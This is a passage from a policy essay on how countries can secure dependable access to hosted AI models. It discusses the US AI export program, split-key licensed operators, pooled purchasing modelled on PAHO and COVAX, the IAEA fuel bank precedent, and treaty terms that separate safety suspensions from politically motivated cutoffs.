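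Two declarations followed in November. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) supports advanced AI that is "widely available to all", but no hospital could enforce that goal. The San Francisco Declaration aims to prevent the unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists officials from ten countries as signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. These countries, none of which is in the EU, Africa or Latin America, may have an advantage if access to restricted models requires shared security standards.

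### The American AI exports program

The United States also has a program to sell its AI abroad, which President Trump created in July 2025. Groups of American companies assemble packages that include hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications, and officials offer the approved packages to foreign buyers. Companies had submitted 78 applications to the program by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

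Under the US AI export program, sellers get most of the promises. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) lists faster reviews of export licenses, priority for federal credit and diplomatic support. Even this help is uncertain, since the law firm Pillsbury says only that approved packages "may" receive it. The foreign buyer gets a contract with the companies, but if the US government later cuts off the model, the companies can cite the order. The buyer would then have no claim under the program against the government that recommended the package.

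A complete package can also worsen the hold-up problem. If a ministry's chips, cloud service and model are all American, a single government can interrupt everything, whereas a ministry that buys them from different countries can replace one after a dispute. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the June order showed officials no longer considered the program's strategy relevant. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, thought the order could be a one-off but still expected companies to need contingency plans.

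The program would be more convincing if the US government shared the buyer's risk. Governments already insure exporters against political trouble abroad. Washington could similarly agree to compensate foreign buyers when its own orders interrupt a package it promoted. The compensation would be a small expense if the order were necessary for security, but officials would have to justify it to Congress if the order were unnecessary.

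### A licensed operator in each country

Under a more ambitious agreement, a developer would license one company in each member country to run its model there. The developer would supply encrypted weights and regular updates. The licensed company would guard the weights, block misuse and keep serving customers if the developer or the US government withdrew. A national regulator would inspect the company, and a treaty could set the same rules in every member country.

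The operator's independence depends on who can unlock the weights. If the developer's computers have to approve every restart, the developer can end the service by refusing. Cryptographers can instead split the key into five shares, any three of which unlock the weights. If the developer, the US government, the host government and two neutral institutions each held one share, the developer and the US government could not stop the service if the other three wanted it to continue. The host government would still need help from at least two of the others to unlock the weights.

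If a member broke the agreement by copying the weights, however, no fine could undo the damage, and encrypted hardware is weakest against a government that controls the building where it is kept. The US government would therefore probably refuse to license the best models under such an agreement. It might license models that are six months old, but by then an open-weight model may be almost as good and would not require a treaty. Such an agreement makes most sense for countries that want a better model than the open ones and already have the secure sites to protect it.

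### An international buyer

Poor countries could buy hosted access together instead of having their own operators. The Pan American Health Organization has bought vaccines this way for countries in Latin America and the Caribbean since the late 1970s. A similar body for AI access would collect orders from its members, sign contracts with several developers, and divide the tokens by population or need. Fifty countries of two million people each would become a single customer representing 100 million people. The body could also pay for one set of tests in Hausa or Khmer, so that each ministry doesn't have to repeat them.

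The purchasing body would enforce its contracts mainly by threatening to switch developers. If a developer broke its promise, the body would move its members to another developer's model that it had already tested.

COVAX, the program that bought COVID-19 vaccines for poorer countries, shows the risk of relying on a supplier's promise. It planned to deliver two billion doses in 2021 and depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India that spring, the Indian government stopped most exports to keep the doses for its own people. COVAX's contract with the company gave it little protection against the government's decision, and it delivered less than half of what it had planned that year.

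An AI buyer should therefore use suppliers under different governments and own some machines that can run open models as a shared fallback.

### The nuclear fuel precedent

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear power for more than fifty years. Most reactors need uranium that is 3% to 5% uranium-235, compared with 0.7% in nature. Enrichment plants raise the share, and the same kind of plant can raise it to about 90%, which is suitable for a bomb. Supplier countries would therefore rather sell fuel than see their customers build enrichment plants, much as supporters of hosted access would rather sell access to a model than release its weights.

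Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognized their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The treaty set no quantities and gave no one the power to make a supplier deliver. A dissatisfied country could complain, or leave the treaty on three months' notice.

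Customers learned from later disputes not to trust supply contracts too much. In 1963, the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur reactors for 30 years. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 1978, Congress passed a law that required stricter inspections even under existing agreements, and American supplies ended a few years later. France took over as supplier in 1982. The American policy had a serious safety purpose, but India still lost fuel that the United States had promised by contract.

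Iran bought a share in Eurodif, a French enrichment company, in the 1970s and expected part of its output. After the 1979 revolution, France and Iran disputed payments and deliveries, and Iran never received any enriched uranium. Iranian officials have often cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home. It probably wasn't their only reason, since an enrichment program also brings a country closer to a bomb.

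The IAEA fuel bank tries to make supply less political. Donors gave about $150 million, a third of it from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that had the backing of the investor Warren Buffett. The bank holds up to 90 tons of enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough for the core of one large reactor, and has had stock since 2019. It works like this:

1. A country loses its supply for reasons that aren't commercial or technical, and can't replace it on the market or from another government.
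2. The IAEA's director general checks that the country has a full inspection agreement and no unresolved problem with its nuclear material.
3. The country pays the market price in advance, and the bank uses the money to restock.

The conditions are public, and the director general can apply them without a vote on each request. The country doesn't have to give up its right to enrich uranium. Even so, six members of the IAEA's board, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, abstained when it approved the bank in 2010. Many developing countries feared the bank would become an excuse to deny them enrichment later. Some also had their own industries to protect, and Brazil has continued to enrich uranium.

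The UAE, by contrast, gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, but obtained a clause that lets it seek new terms if a neighbor gets a better deal. It then signed fuel contracts with six companies, including American, Russian and French ones, and contributed $10 million to the fuel bank. This combination of equal treatment, several suppliers and a shared reserve is close to what Leicht recommends for AI.

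The comparison with reactor fuel fails when it comes to reserves. A reactor refuels every year or two, so its operator has months to find another supplier, and stored fuel remains useful for years. An API can stop working within seconds, and its users can't store answers to questions that haven't come up yet. Prepaid tokens don't help, because they still depend on the provider to honor them. A ministry can store some results, such as translated textbooks or finished software, but not advice on a future patient's case.

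A country could store a model's weights and the chips to run them. For a closed model, that would be like filling the fuel bank with enrichment plants, because the reserve would contain what the supplier wants to withhold. An AI bank would therefore have to hold open models, or closed ones under arrangements like the split key. It would also have to replace them often, because a three-year-old model is much less useful than a new one.

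### Who can bargain

Countries with something to offer in return can get better terms. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Chatham House suggests that countries use such specialized capabilities, along with their energy, location and markets, to bargain for guaranteed long-term access to models. Leicht adds to this list the factories and laboratories that will turn ideas from AI into medicines and robots, an area where Europe, Japan and South Korea are strong.

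These assets differ in how quickly they work. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines, factories could keep using the ones they had, and American AI companies might not face a shortage for a year or more. A hospital that lost access to its model would be affected the same day. A threat to withhold machines is therefore more useful for negotiating an agreement in advance than for ending a cutoff. A country that hosts a large American data center can respond much faster by switching off the power. Closing a large market such as the EU's would also hurt American companies quickly, but European firms would lose the models too.

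Some critics object that any access agreement invites coercion, because the more a country adapts to the access, the easier it is to pressure. Access can become a reward for political concessions. Ahead of technology talks with Washington, a European Commission spokesman told Axios that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Al Majalla predicts that conditional access will divide America's allies into tiers, with some getting the strongest models and others becoming ordinary customers.

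Concern about dependence is a good reason to reject an exclusive deal, but not every deal. A country that buys hosted AI without an agreement is also dependent, and has fewer rights. An agreement makes the country safer if it shortens the time needed to switch suppliers, for instance by paying for compatible software and regular tests of a second model. The country becomes less safe if the agreement requires exclusive purchases or lets the supplier's government add unrelated demands later.

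The poorest countries have the weakest bargaining position. They don't make chip equipment, many are short of electricity, and their markets are tiny. At the prices used earlier, 10,000 nurses would spend about $25,000 a year on tokens, so no developer would worry about losing their business. These countries may be more likely to suffer from neglect than from deliberate pressure, because a supplier that runs short of capacity has little to lose by serving them last.

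Buying access together would help poor countries, but even 100 million poor customers may matter less to a developer than one large bank. Richer countries could include poorer ones in their own deals with developers. If the host of a one-gigawatt data center reserved 1% of its capacity for poor countries, they would have 10 megawatts, enough for several thousand chips. The host would have to enforce this promise, since the poor countries couldn't.

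### Allowing safety suspensions but not political ones

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to the G7 summit that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). No responsible provider can promise that, because it may have to withdraw a model that helps people attack hospitals. An agreement has to let providers act in such cases without letting a government use them as a pretext for cutting off access.

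Agreements can't make hosted access dependable by banning bad motives, because officials can sincerely fear a model and also dislike the company that made it, and they may have to keep some of their evidence secret. Trade law has the same difficulty. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let countries restrict trade to protect essential security interests. In 2022, WTO panels found that American steel and aluminum tariffs didn't qualify for this exception. The United States rejected the rulings, insisting that no outside body could judge its security.

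A better approach is to set conditions that a genuine safety suspension could usually meet and a political one usually couldn't. The agreement might have these terms:

1. The supplier's government must identify a specific dangerous ability and show that people can't already get it from a model they can download.
2. It must choose the narrowest measure that works, such as blocking one technique or restoring an older version, before it suspends a whole model.
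3. If it considers the model safe enough for the general public at home, it can't withhold it from the public in member countries. Restrictions on particular customers need evidence about those customers.
4. It can act immediately in an emergency, but it must show its evidence to an independent technical panel within three days. The suspension ends after 14 days unless the panel confirms it.
5. Hospitals and other essential services keep access to an older model throughout.
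6. If the panel finds the suspension unjustified, customers receive compensation from money that the supplier's government deposited in advance.
7. Developers must tell the panel when their government asks for a "voluntary" delay or restriction, and the same rules apply to it.

The terms would apply to suspensions of whole models, countries or nationalities, so a provider could still close the account of a customer it caught breaking the rules.

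The June order would have met some of these conditions. Older Claude models stayed available, so most essential services could have continued. But if Anthropic's tests were right, the order would have failed other conditions, because a downloadable Chinese model already had the ability in question and a new filter was a narrower remedy than a ban on all foreigners. The panel would have examined the evidence by Monday, June 15. If it had found the evidence weak, the order would have expired on June 26, only four days before the controls actually ended. Customers would also have received an independent explanation and possibly compensation.

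The panel would need people who can test frontier models and keep secrets, and members would have to accept experts from outside their own governments. It would also need model access that no single government could withdraw. Britain's institute has the expertise, but its experience in September shows why an informal arrangement isn't enough.

The current US government seems unlikely to accept a foreign panel's binding judgment on security. It might accept an advisory panel in return for things it wants, such as data centers, sales and stricter protection of weights abroad. An advisory opinion couldn't restore access to a model, but foreign customers would learn from it whether the danger was real, and American companies could cite it when asking for an exemption.

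A binding agreement could make a political cutoff rarer, shorter and more expensive to impose, but it couldn't force a determined government to turn a model back on. The country in the earlier example could justify spending $20 million a year on a fallback. If an agreement halved the chance of a cutoff, that amount would fall to about $10 million.
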